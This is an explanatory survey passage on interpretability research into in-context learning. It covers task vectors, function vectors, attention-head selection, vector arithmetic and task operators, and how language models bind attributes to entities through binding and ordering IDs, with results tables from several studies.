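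The vector depends mainly on the task rather than the particular prompt. For each task, Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors in LLaMA 7B from different examples and dummy queries, and the vectors for one task lay closer to each other than to those for other tasks. Hendel and colleagues call θ a task vector, a term that already referred to a direction in the space of a model's weights.

The second run contains no examples, so it can't show what the model relies on when examples are available. Hendel and colleagues therefore gave the model examples of one task and overwrote the state at the last arrow with the vector for another. When the examples showed the last letter of each list and the vector came from prompts for the first letter, the model performed the vector's task in 78% of cases. It did so in 77% of cases with a vector for capital letters and examples of the next letter in the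 alphabet, and in 95% with a vector for "-ing" forms and examples of the past tense. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the model mostly followed the vector. The test covers only three pairs of tasks.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

A hidden state contains more than the task, and the patch doesn't show which components put the task there. Only attention heads can move information from the examples to the last token, so Todd and colleagues tested every head separately. The procedure, a form of causal mediation analysis, has five steps:

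1. For each task t, run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each. Average the output of each head at the last token, and call this average ā(head, t).
2. Take another prompt for the task and shuffle the outputs of its examples, so that "slow" might follow "hot" and "sad" might follow "up". The model can no longer infer the task reliably. Record the probability it gives to the correct answer y.
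3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace the output of one head with ā(head, t). The head's indirect effect is the gain in the probability of the correct answer:

   effect = P(y, with the head's output replaced) − P(y, on the shuffled prompt)

4. Average this effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all the tasks, and rank the heads.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the highest-ranked heads:

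   v(t) = sum over the top heads of ā(head, t)

The result v(t) is the function vector for the task. If inserting one head's average output raises the probability of "cold" from 0.10 to 0.15, that head's effect is 0.05. The strongest head in GPT-J had an average effect of about 0.053, so no single head restores the task. Todd and colleagues used the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, because adding more helped little on most tasks. For Llama 2 70B, they used 100 of 5,120 heads.

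Since the ranking averages over tasks, the same heads supply every function vector, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. On prompts with examples, these heads attend mostly to the examples' outputs, such as "Red" and "Green". Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On random repeated text, only three of the ten heads selected in GPT-J clearly behave this way.

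### Using the vector in other prompts

To use a function vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model:

new h = h + v(t)

In GPT-J, this happens at layer 9. This method adds the vector to the hidden state, whereas Hendel and colleagues replace the state. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

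| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, query alone | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, query alone | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These scores count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's ability the vector can restore. The query alone is a harder test, because shuffled examples still show what kind of answer to give. On 34 further tasks, the vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B with the query alone. Some vectors had little effect in GPT-J, including those for giving synonyms and for naming an athlete's sport.

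Selecting heads matters. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole hidden state instead, GPT-J reached only 9.5% on the six tasks. The good results of Hendel and colleagues are compatible with this, because they overwrote the state rather than adding to it and searched for the best layer.

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences that don't resemble a list of examples. Todd and colleagues inserted words into sentence openings, added the vector, including at each new token, and checked whether an antonym appeared in GPT-J's next five tokens. With an opening that introduces a word and continues with "means", the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. For "limitless", GPT-J wrote "without limits" on its own and "finite" with the vector. The vector could even override a request for a synonym in the text. GPT-J then gave an antonym 52.7% of the time, compared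 with 2.4% without the vector.

The effect can extend beyond the single word the examples called for. With the vector for French translation, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued the text in French.

### How separate examples combine

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, investigated how several examples produce one vector. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they let the last token attend only to the query and one example at a time, which gave a separate vector vᵢ for each example. They then looked for weights that rebuild the vector v of the complete prompt:

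v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The same weights had to work for a whole batch of prompts, so w₃ describes the third position in general rather than a particular example. The average cosine between the rebuilt vector and the real one was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The rebuilt vectors also produced most of the real vectors' effect on the model's answers.

This result follows partly from how attention works, since a head's output is always a weighted sum over positions. But fixed weights weren't guaranteed to fit many prompts, because a head can distribute its attention differently for each one.

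In ordinary prompts, the heads tend to attend more to later examples, but their attention changes when some examples are more informative than others. If the task is to capitalise words, "Paris → Paris" is ambiguous because it also fits copying. Wang and colleagues found that when prompts mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. The effect was stronger when the examples could attend to earlier examples, which lets the model compare them before the heads collect information about the task.

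### More than a list of likely answers

A function vector might only make a set of words more likely. The vector for capitals would then raise the scores of all capitals, and the rest of the prompt would determine which one the model outputs. Applying the unembedding directly to the vectors gives this idea some support. For capitals in GPT-J, the top words are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and for past tenses they include "received" and "changed". For antonyms, they are words such as "negate" and "counterpart", which relate to opposites but are mostly not the answers. For French translation, they are meaningless fragments.

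Todd and colleagues tested the idea by constructing new vectors to match the word probabilities given by the originals. One version matched only the 100 most probable tokens, and the other matched the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. They then used the new vectors as function vectors, again giving the model only the query.

| Task | Original | Copy matching 100 tokens | Copy matching all tokens |
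|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |

For most tasks, matching only the top 100 tokens isn't enough. Copies that match all 50,000 token scores do better, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-J computes those scores from only 4,096 numbers, so a vector that reproduced them exactly would have to point in almost the same direction as the original. The 100-token copy did better only for capitals, where both copies' results varied widely between runs.

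When Todd and colleagues added the vector for capitals to a prompt about South Africa, the log-probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7, and that of "Johannes", the start of "Johannesburg", rose by 4.2. "London" and "Moscow" gained only 1.3 and 1.1, even though they are among the top words in the vector itself. The largest gains went to South African cities, so the later layers must have combined the vector with the query.

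*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) supports this conclusion with tests on 12 tasks and six models. Function vectors often made a model perform a task even though the logit lens did not show the right answer at any layer. The reverse, where the logit lens showed the right answer but the vector failed to make the model perform the task, occurred in only 3 of 72 task-model pairs.

### Adding and subtracting functions

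If function vectors stand for tasks, it may be possible to build a new task by combining them. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model can copy the first item (Italy), copy the last item (France), or give the capital of the first (Rome). They combined these three tasks to get the capital of the last item, Paris:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

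To see why this could work, suppose that each vector had just two numbers, one for the position and one for the operation. Let −1 mean the first item and 1 the last, and let 0 mean copying and 1 mean giving the capital. Last-copy is then (1, 0), first-capital is (−1, 1) and first-copy is (−1, 0). The formula gives

(1, 0) + (−1, 1) − (−1, 0) = (1, 1)

which means the last item and its capital. Real function vectors follow this pattern only if the model represents the position and the operation more or less independently.

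In GPT-J, the combined vector gave the right capital 60% of the time. This was better than a vector extracted from examples of the complete task (15%), and even better than giving the model ten such examples (32%). GPT-J may find it easier to infer each simple task from examples than to infer the combination. Other operations gave mixed results:

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
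|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The advantage for capitals doesn't hold in every model either. In Llama 2 13B, the combined vector reached 37% and the extracted one 73%, while in Llama 2 70B both were above 90%. Combined vectors reached at most 17% on translation into French in all three models.

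All of these combinations involve selecting a word and then transforming it. Todd and colleagues suggest that the method may depend on this division, because a model could use separate mechanisms for the two steps. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) instead combined two transformations, using vectors that were trained rather than extracted from attention heads. Adding the vectors for antonyms and French translation gave a usable vector for French antonyms, although a vector trained on the combined task did better.

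### Offset, matrix and function vector

Word-vector offsets, relation matrices and function vectors can all take a model from "Japan" to "Tokyo", but they do so in different ways.

| | Word-vector offset | Relation matrix (LRE) | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Difference between the vectors of two related words | Derivatives of the model at a few subjects | Average outputs of a few attention heads |
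| Acts on | The input word's vector | The subject's hidden state | The hidden state at the last token |
| Operation | Addition | Multiplication, then addition of a constant | Addition, followed by the model's remaining layers |
| Result | A vector near the answer's vector | An estimate of the model's final hidden state | The model's own next-token prediction |

A function vector selects a computation that the later layers carry out, whereas an offset or a matrix computes the answer itself. The vector for finding capitals, for example, doesn't contain the capital of Japan or a rule for finding it. Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference to a function in a computer program, which one part of the program can pass to another to specify which function to run.

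Antonyms show why a function vector can't simply be an offset. Suppose that adding a fixed vector v turned every word into its opposite. Then

big + v = small and small + v = big

Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2v = big, so v would have to be zero, and "big" would be its own opposite. A matrix can avoid this, for example by reversing the direction in which the two words differ. Adding a fixed vector has the same problem with any cycle, such as the days of the week.

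Yet one function vector handles such cycles. With the vector for the next item in a series, GPT-J gave Monday for Sunday, January for December, and "a" for "z". A second vector made it give the previous item in the same series. But Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a single task vector in Llama-7B worked for antonyms but failed on some other two-way tasks, such as swapping upper and lower case.

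Language models sometimes use something close to an offset. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied the logit lens to the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium as it answered a question about the capital of Poland. At layer 18, the top word at the last token was "Poland". The MLP output at layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw". They then gave the model nonsense text that led it to repeat a country's name, and replaced the outputs of the late MLP layers with the layer 19 output from the Poland question. When the country was China, this same vector moved the prediction towards "Beijing".

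The right capital became the top word in 21.3% of cases across all the countries tested. Similar vectors worked in 53.5% of cases for capitalising words and 7.8% for forming past tenses. The model used this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, which are also the ones that offsets between word vectors represent well.

### Why function vectors fail in late layers

The offset-like vectors in GPT-2 Medium act in the last third of the model, while function vectors work best in the early and middle layers. The effect of function vectors falls to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the drop comes after layer 48.

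Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a vector added at layer 9 is still part of the sum at the end. If the vector directly turned the query's representation into the answer's, it should therefore work about as well when added late. After the last layer, only the unembedding U remains, and apart from the usual rescaling of the hidden state,

U·(h + v) = U·h + U·v

The second term is the same for every query, so at this point the vector for capitals can only raise the scores of words like "Moscow" and "Paris", whichever country the prompt names. At layer 9, by contrast, GPT-J still has most of its layers left to combine the vector with the country. The failure in late layers is therefore evidence that the vector needs further processing to produce an answer.

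The drop might also have other causes. Hidden states tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so adding the same vector changes a late state proportionally less. A vector added late can still influence the output if it suits that layer. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trained separate vectors for different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well the task's answers could be read from the hidden states. Vectors added in early layers made the answers easier to read only several layers later, while those added in late layers had this effect immediately. The shift from delayed to immediate effects came between layers 18 and 20 of 32. So there are at least two ways to steer a model towards a task, and function vectors taken from middle-layer heads seem to use the one that depends on computation in later layers.

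This fits the order of events in factual recall, where information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does. A function vector added in an early or middle layer could take the place of the words that name the relation, and attention heads in the upper layers could then extract the matching attribute. A vector added after those heads have run cannot change what they extract.

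## What is inside a function vector, and when is one vector not enough?

A function vector taken from antonym examples makes a model produce antonyms, even in ordinary sentences, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it may not be the model's general concept of "opposite". Function vectors can change substantially when the examples are in French or take the form of multiple-choice questions. They also fail on some tasks that the model can learn from examples.

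### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before researchers found function vectors, they attributed in-context learning mainly to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. Copying works for repeated text, but in "hot → cold, big →" the word "big" appears only once, so there is no earlier continuation to copy.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A head's induction score measures how strongly it attends to the correct earlier token when a random sequence of 50 tokens occurs twice. Its function-vector score is its indirect effect, as in Todd and colleagues' procedure. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped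 by 5 to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were at about the same percentile for function-vector score.

This correlation can mislead researchers who test heads by removing them. Yin and Steinhardt removed selected heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when they left the top function-vector heads in place, this difference disappeared in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they left the top induction heads in place. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

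Earlier studies credited induction heads partly because they used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more in most of the models, although the gap shrinks as the models get larger.

The two kinds of head also seem to be related in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction first helps models develop function-vector heads, but they have not tested whether those heads can form without it.

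### Recognising the possible answers and choosing one

Examples in a prompt can convey more than one kind of information. When the task is to classify film reviews, the labels show that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and the review-label pairs show which reviews get which label. Researchers use "task recognition" for picking up the set of labels and "task learning" for picking up the mapping from inputs to labels. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate attention heads for each.

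A head gets a high recognition score if a large part of its output lies in the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. It gets a high learning score if that part favours the correct label over the others. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "positive" and (0, 1, 0) for "negative", and the review is favourable. A head that outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) promotes both labels equally, so it helps only with recognition. A head that outputs (0.2, −0.2, 0) contributes less, but it promotes "positive" and suppresses "negative".

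Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama 3 8B and tested the model on seven classification datasets. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were labels from the prompt from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but reduced accuracy by about 30%. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads made little difference.

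Removing induction heads did nearly the same damage as removing recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped considerably. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but the tests differ. When Yang and colleagues removed induction heads, they included those that also had high function-vector scores. They also tested classification, where the answer is usually a label that already appears in the prompt, so copying is more useful than it is for antonyms.

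Summing the outputs of each kind of head gives a vector that can be added to prompts without examples. For classification, the recognition heads' vector restored most of the accuracy, and the learning heads' vector restored less. The learning heads' vector worked better for writing reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed set of answers. A vector that works well for classification may therefore carry little more than the set of labels.

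Recognition can also mean identifying a task from training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of a fixed number of Markov chains, which are tables of the probability of each next symbol given the current one. With few chains, the networks memorised the tables. They combined information from the whole sequence into a vector that identified the chain, and later layers used this vector to retrieve the stored probabilities. With many chains, the networks formed an induction head, which estimates the probabilities from what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol and also works for new chains. With an intermediate number of chains, the networks first learned this general method and later switched to memorisation.

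These small networks use task vectors to represent tasks already stored in their weights, and mostly use a different mechanism for new tasks. It is unknown whether language models also use different mechanisms for stored and new tasks.

### Changing the format of the examples

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a function vector stays the same when the same relation appears in a different format. They presented seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect, in three formats: a list of examples in English, a list involving French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions. They ran 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

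One ranking of the attention heads used the causal test for function vectors. The other used representational similarity analysis, which compares a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. A head scores highly if its outputs are more similar for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, whatever the prompts' format. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that score highest on this second measure.

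Function vectors depended heavily on format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, even across different relations. Vectors for the same relation had a cosine close to zero when one came from lists and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, partly because of how their heads were chosen. The top 20 heads for function vectors and the top 20 for concept vectors shared at most four heads in any of the models.

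The difference also affected the models' answers. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed antonym examples with translations into French, then ended with a word such as "salty". Llama 3.1 70B initially gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each format and recorded which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

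| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English list | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French list | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the multiple-choice answers were letters in brackets. The function vector therefore encoded the language or layout of its examples as well as the relation.

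Concept vectors are closer to a general concept than function vectors are, but adding one had almost no effect when the prompt contained only a query. It helped only when the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Patching did not identify the concept heads as causes of the right answer, even when the patch came from a prompt in another format. Patching from a prompt in another format again identified the function-vector heads, so their outputs must have some effect across formats.

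Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation before other heads act on it, or might belong to a backup mechanism, but they tested neither idea. Either way, these models contain a representation of "antonym" that is fairly independent of format, but their ability to learn from examples doesn't seem to depend on it.

### Different heads can carry the same task

The causal test is slow because it requires a separate run for every head on every corrupted prompt. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) chose heads using only one run per prompt. They used a large body of text to estimate each head's usual output at a colon. They subtracted this estimate from the head's average output at the colon before the answer in prompts for a task, and chose the ten heads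 with the largest differences.

A vector can contain the heads' full outputs or only the deviations, which gives four combinations to compare. The table shows the share of 120 queries that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly with each vector and no examples.

| Task | Causal heads, full outputs | Causal heads, deviations | Deviation heads, full outputs | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
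| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The two selections shared only two or three of their ten heads, and the deviation heads were in earlier layers. Neither selection was better overall. Heads chosen by deviation failed almost completely for capitals and currencies, while those chosen causally did badly on translation. In GPT-J, the selections shared four to seven heads and gave similar results. So a task doesn't always have a single function vector that every good method will find. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, two largely different sets of heads can make the model produce antonyms.

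In GPT-2 small, the deviation vector for capitals made the model name a capital for all 120 queries, but almost never the right one. The vector also promoted capitals that appeared nowhere in the experiment, so it represented the whole category, not just the answers in the examples. Adler and colleagues therefore found that the vector in this very small model promotes a type of answer without selecting the one that fits the query. Todd and colleagues had argued that function vectors in GPT-J do more than this.

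### A task vector as one blended example

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single example made by blending all the examples in the prompt. Their argument starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention. Apart from a scaling factor, such a model can use examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) by building a matrix and applying it to the query x:

W = y₁·x₁ᵀ + … + yₙ·xₙᵀ, then answer = W·x

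Now replace the examples with one blend, whose input x̄ is a weighted sum of all the inputs and whose output ȳ is the same weighted sum of the outputs. The matrix becomes ȳ·x̄ᵀ, so

answer = ȳ·(x̄·x)

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the answer to any query is a multiple of ȳ. In other words, the matrix has rank one.

This should be a problem for a task that includes its own inverse, such as switching the case of letters. Let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1). Two separate examples, "a → A" and "A → a", give a matrix that swaps the two numbers, as required. An equal blend of the examples gives x̄ = ȳ = (0.5, 0.5), and the answer to both queries is then (0.25, 0.25), which is equally close to both letters.

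Other weights don't help. If a rank-one matrix sends x to y and y to x, both must be multiples of ȳ, so y = c·x for some number c. Applying the matrix to y then gives

x = W·y = c·W·x = c·y = c²·x

so c must be 1 or −1. The first case is copying. The second would fit antonyms if opposite words had opposite vectors.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt:

| Task | Task vector, each direction separately | Examples, directions mixed | Task vector, directions mixed |
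|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% and 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% and 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% and 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and Spanish | 88% and 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Antonyms | not applicable | 83% | 73% |
| Copying letters | not applicable | 100% | 98% |

The pattern matches the prediction. With the vector for switching case, the model could find the right letter but not the right case.

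Taken literally, though, the argument would also rule out task vectors for capitalising letters, since a rank-one matrix can't send both "a" to "A" and "b" to "B". Yet task vectors work well for capitalising. So they don't fail on all one-to-one mappings, and the real model must be using its own knowledge of the alphabet. One blended example may be enough to indicate a familiar task such as capitalising, but a blend of "a → A" and "B → b" leaves the direction unclear.

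If one vector acts like one example, several vectors should work better. In Llama-13B, Dong and colleagues placed a different vector at every arrow in prompts with four examples. Accuracy on the mixed tasks was 67.2% with no vector, 70.4% with one, and 72.5% with several, so using several vectors instead of one helped slightly, as predicted.

### Replacing the vector with an operator

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from a fact about ordinary attention. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so any attention it pays to the examples reduces what is left for the rest of the prompt. Let w be the share that is left, u′ the output that the head would have if it ignored the examples, and b the part of its output that comes from the examples. Then

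u = w·u′ + b

This is exact for every head and prompt. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the examples, its usual output u′ shrinks to 0.3·u′ before b is added. Adding a function vector does not shrink u′.

A task operator stores w and b for every head, averaged over prompts, and applies them when the model runs without examples. Because w multiplies the head's current output, the effect depends on the query. The method has separate values for the fixed words of the prompt template, the words of the query, and the words that the model generates. The averaging makes it an approximation. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

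| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 49% | 37% | 67% | 69% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 59% | 74% | 64% | 79% | 91% |

The operator also tends not to help where examples don't. On two sets of harder questions, the Llama models gained little or nothing from either the examples or the operator. This suggests that the operator captures the effect of the examples and not just a general improvement.

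Much of the advantage on harder tasks comes from where the operator acts. When Xiong and colleagues applied it only to the template words in Qwen3 4B, it still scored 67% on translation, but its accuracy on reversal fell from 39% to 8%. Scaling and addition were both necessary there, since using only one of them gave 0% accuracy on translation, reversal and three other tasks. Addition alone can still work in some cases, as an ordinary function vector scored 95% on capitalisation in the same model.

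### When task representations appear

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated where in a prompt the transferable state forms. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and prompts that alternate between "Q:" and "A:". Like Hendel and colleagues, they copied hidden states from prompts with examples into prompts without examples.

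The state at the colon just before the answer transferred the task well. For most tasks, the states at "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A" transferred almost nothing. Yet a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from the state at any of these tokens, with nearly perfect accuracy. Accuracy stayed high among tasks with the same vocabulary, although differences in vocabulary might explain part of the overall result. Information about the task is therefore present through most of the prompt, but a state that can make the model perform the task forms mainly just before the answer.

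One of these states can also fail to cover every task in a prompt. Li and colleagues gave the models prompts that required a different task for each word in a list. Patching the state at the colon restored only the first task, and states for the later tasks formed at the commas before each answer. Patching only the states at the commas didn't fully restore the later tasks, so the model seems to spread this information over several tokens. When all the words required the same task, a single patch sometimes worked for the whole answer.

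States taken after more examples worked better for 12 of the 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. Even with 32 examples, the transferred state recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. Counting may require the model to keep track of intermediate results in several places, which copying a single state can't reproduce.

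Models don't have to store a task compactly. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch to infer a linear rule from examples. Transferring one state reduced the average squared error to about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing, but providing the examples worked better. The states were often noisy and mixed with information about the query, and deeper networks seemed to spread the task over several layers. Strong task vectors formed reliably when training also rewarded the network for solving the task from a single transferred state.

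### Function vectors for negation

Most tests of function vectors use single words. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, used sentences from reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often." One task was to find the negating word, here "not". The other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates, here "call customer service often". They took vectors from ten examples and applied them to new sentences with different combinations of words.

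For finding the negating word, the vectors recovered up to 90% of the answers that GPT-J got right with examples, and 80% for Qwen3 4B. For finding the scope of the negation, they recovered between 0 and 50%, depending on the model, the type of vector and the answer format.

The success with negating words is weaker evidence of a general concept than it seems. Every sentence used "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector that only made these words more likely could do well. Even with the examples in the prompt, the models scored 62% and 64%, no better than a simple baseline at 65%.

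The vectors may have failed on scope partly because the scope is often several words long and the effect of one vector can fade. But they also worked poorly when the model only had to give the last word of the scope. Overwriting the whole hidden state worked better than adding a function vector, so the few heads that make up a function vector may leave out part of what the model needs for this task.

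## How does a model keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

The answer to the prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?" is Rome. Swapping the two cities changes the answer to Paris, even though the prompt contains the same words. A model that kept track only of which words appear couldn't tell which answer is correct. The model also has to keep track of which city goes with which person, a task called binding.

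The model's weights store facts about France but none about this Alice or this Bob, so the model has to link each person to a city as it processes the prompt. It can store those links only in its hidden states.

Some questions also require a fact from the model's weights. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) mostly uses prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand without naming either city. To answer that Bob is in Bangkok, the model has to get his link to Thailand from the prompt and the name of Thailand's capital from its weights.

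### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each entity and each attribute an abstract tag called a binding ID. In the opening example, the hidden states at "Alice" would encode her name and ID 0, and the states at "Paris" would encode the city and ID 0. The states at "Bob" and "Rome" would both encode ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the city whose ID matches his.

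On this hypothesis, the states at "Paris" contain nothing specific to Alice. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA 30B by copying hidden states between prompts. For example, a second prompt might read "Carol lives in Madrid. Dave lives in Oslo." The researcher replaces the states at "Paris" with those at "Madrid" in every layer and leaves all other states unchanged. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Madrid if the copied states encode only Madrid and ID 0, whereas Alice would have no city if they encoded a direct link to Carol.

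The results on the capital-city prompts matched the second prediction. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the person's states as well, the model answered correctly for the new person and spread its probability about evenly for the old one. They call this property factorizability because each set of states can be exchanged separately.

The model might still match people to cities by their positions in the text. LLaMA applies position information at every layer, so researchers can change a hidden state's apparent position without changing the state itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two people's states. If the model matched by position, this would have switched its answers, but they hardly changed. Moving the cities' states had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever city came later, regardless of which person the question was about.

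The ID seems to be a vector added to the rest of the state:

state at a city = vector for the city + vector for the ID

Researchers can't observe an ID vector separately, but they can find the difference between the two IDs, Δ, by subtracting the average state at the first city from the average state at the second, which cancels out the cities themselves.

For example, let the first number in a state identify the city (1 for Paris, 2 for Rome) and let the second be the ID. Paris is then (1, 0), Rome is (2, 1), and Δ is (0, 1). Adding Δ to Paris gives (1, 1), and subtracting it from Rome gives (2, 0). Bob still has ID 1, so the model now answers a question about Bob with Paris. Also swapping the IDs of Alice and Bob should restore the original answers.

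Feng and Steinhardt estimated Δ from 500 samples and made these exchanges in LLaMA 30B. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer the text supports.

| IDs exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Attributes | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

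The scores compare only the attributes in the prompt and correct for the model's preference for later ones. With two candidates, a score near 0% means the model gave the other person's answer almost every time.

In LLaMA 13B, many combinations of existing ID vectors also worked as IDs, as long as the two in use were far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. ID vectors also transfer between tasks. In a task about three people and their countries, ID vectors taken from the same task gave 88% accuracy, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 33% for guessing.

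The exchanges worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models. However, not every task uses binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu 13B, a fine-tuned model, a list of options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. The states at the end of each option encoded the letter and its label together, so the model linked them directly in this task.

### IDs that follow the order of mention

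In these prompts, the first person always goes with the first city, so an ID could record the order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the hidden states that encodes this order, and they call the value along it an ordering ID.

Researchers gave Llama 2 7B texts that list the contents of seven boxes, such as one in which Box Z holds the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map. They collected the model's hidden states at the box's letter in a question about the text, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the boxes' positions along one direction followed the order in which the text mentioned them, regardless of their letters.

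They then moved the state for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two it answered "map". After three it still answered "map", and after four it gave the contents of the fifth box, skipping the fourth. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next.

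The direction encodes order rather than the token's absolute position. Putting filler words in front of the list shifts every box to a later position but keeps the order, and the value along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. The values for each object and box were still strongly correlated in texts that mention them without placing anything in a box. This suggests that the model uses the ordering ID for binding, but that the ID doesn't record that two things are related.

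### Three ways to retrieve an answer

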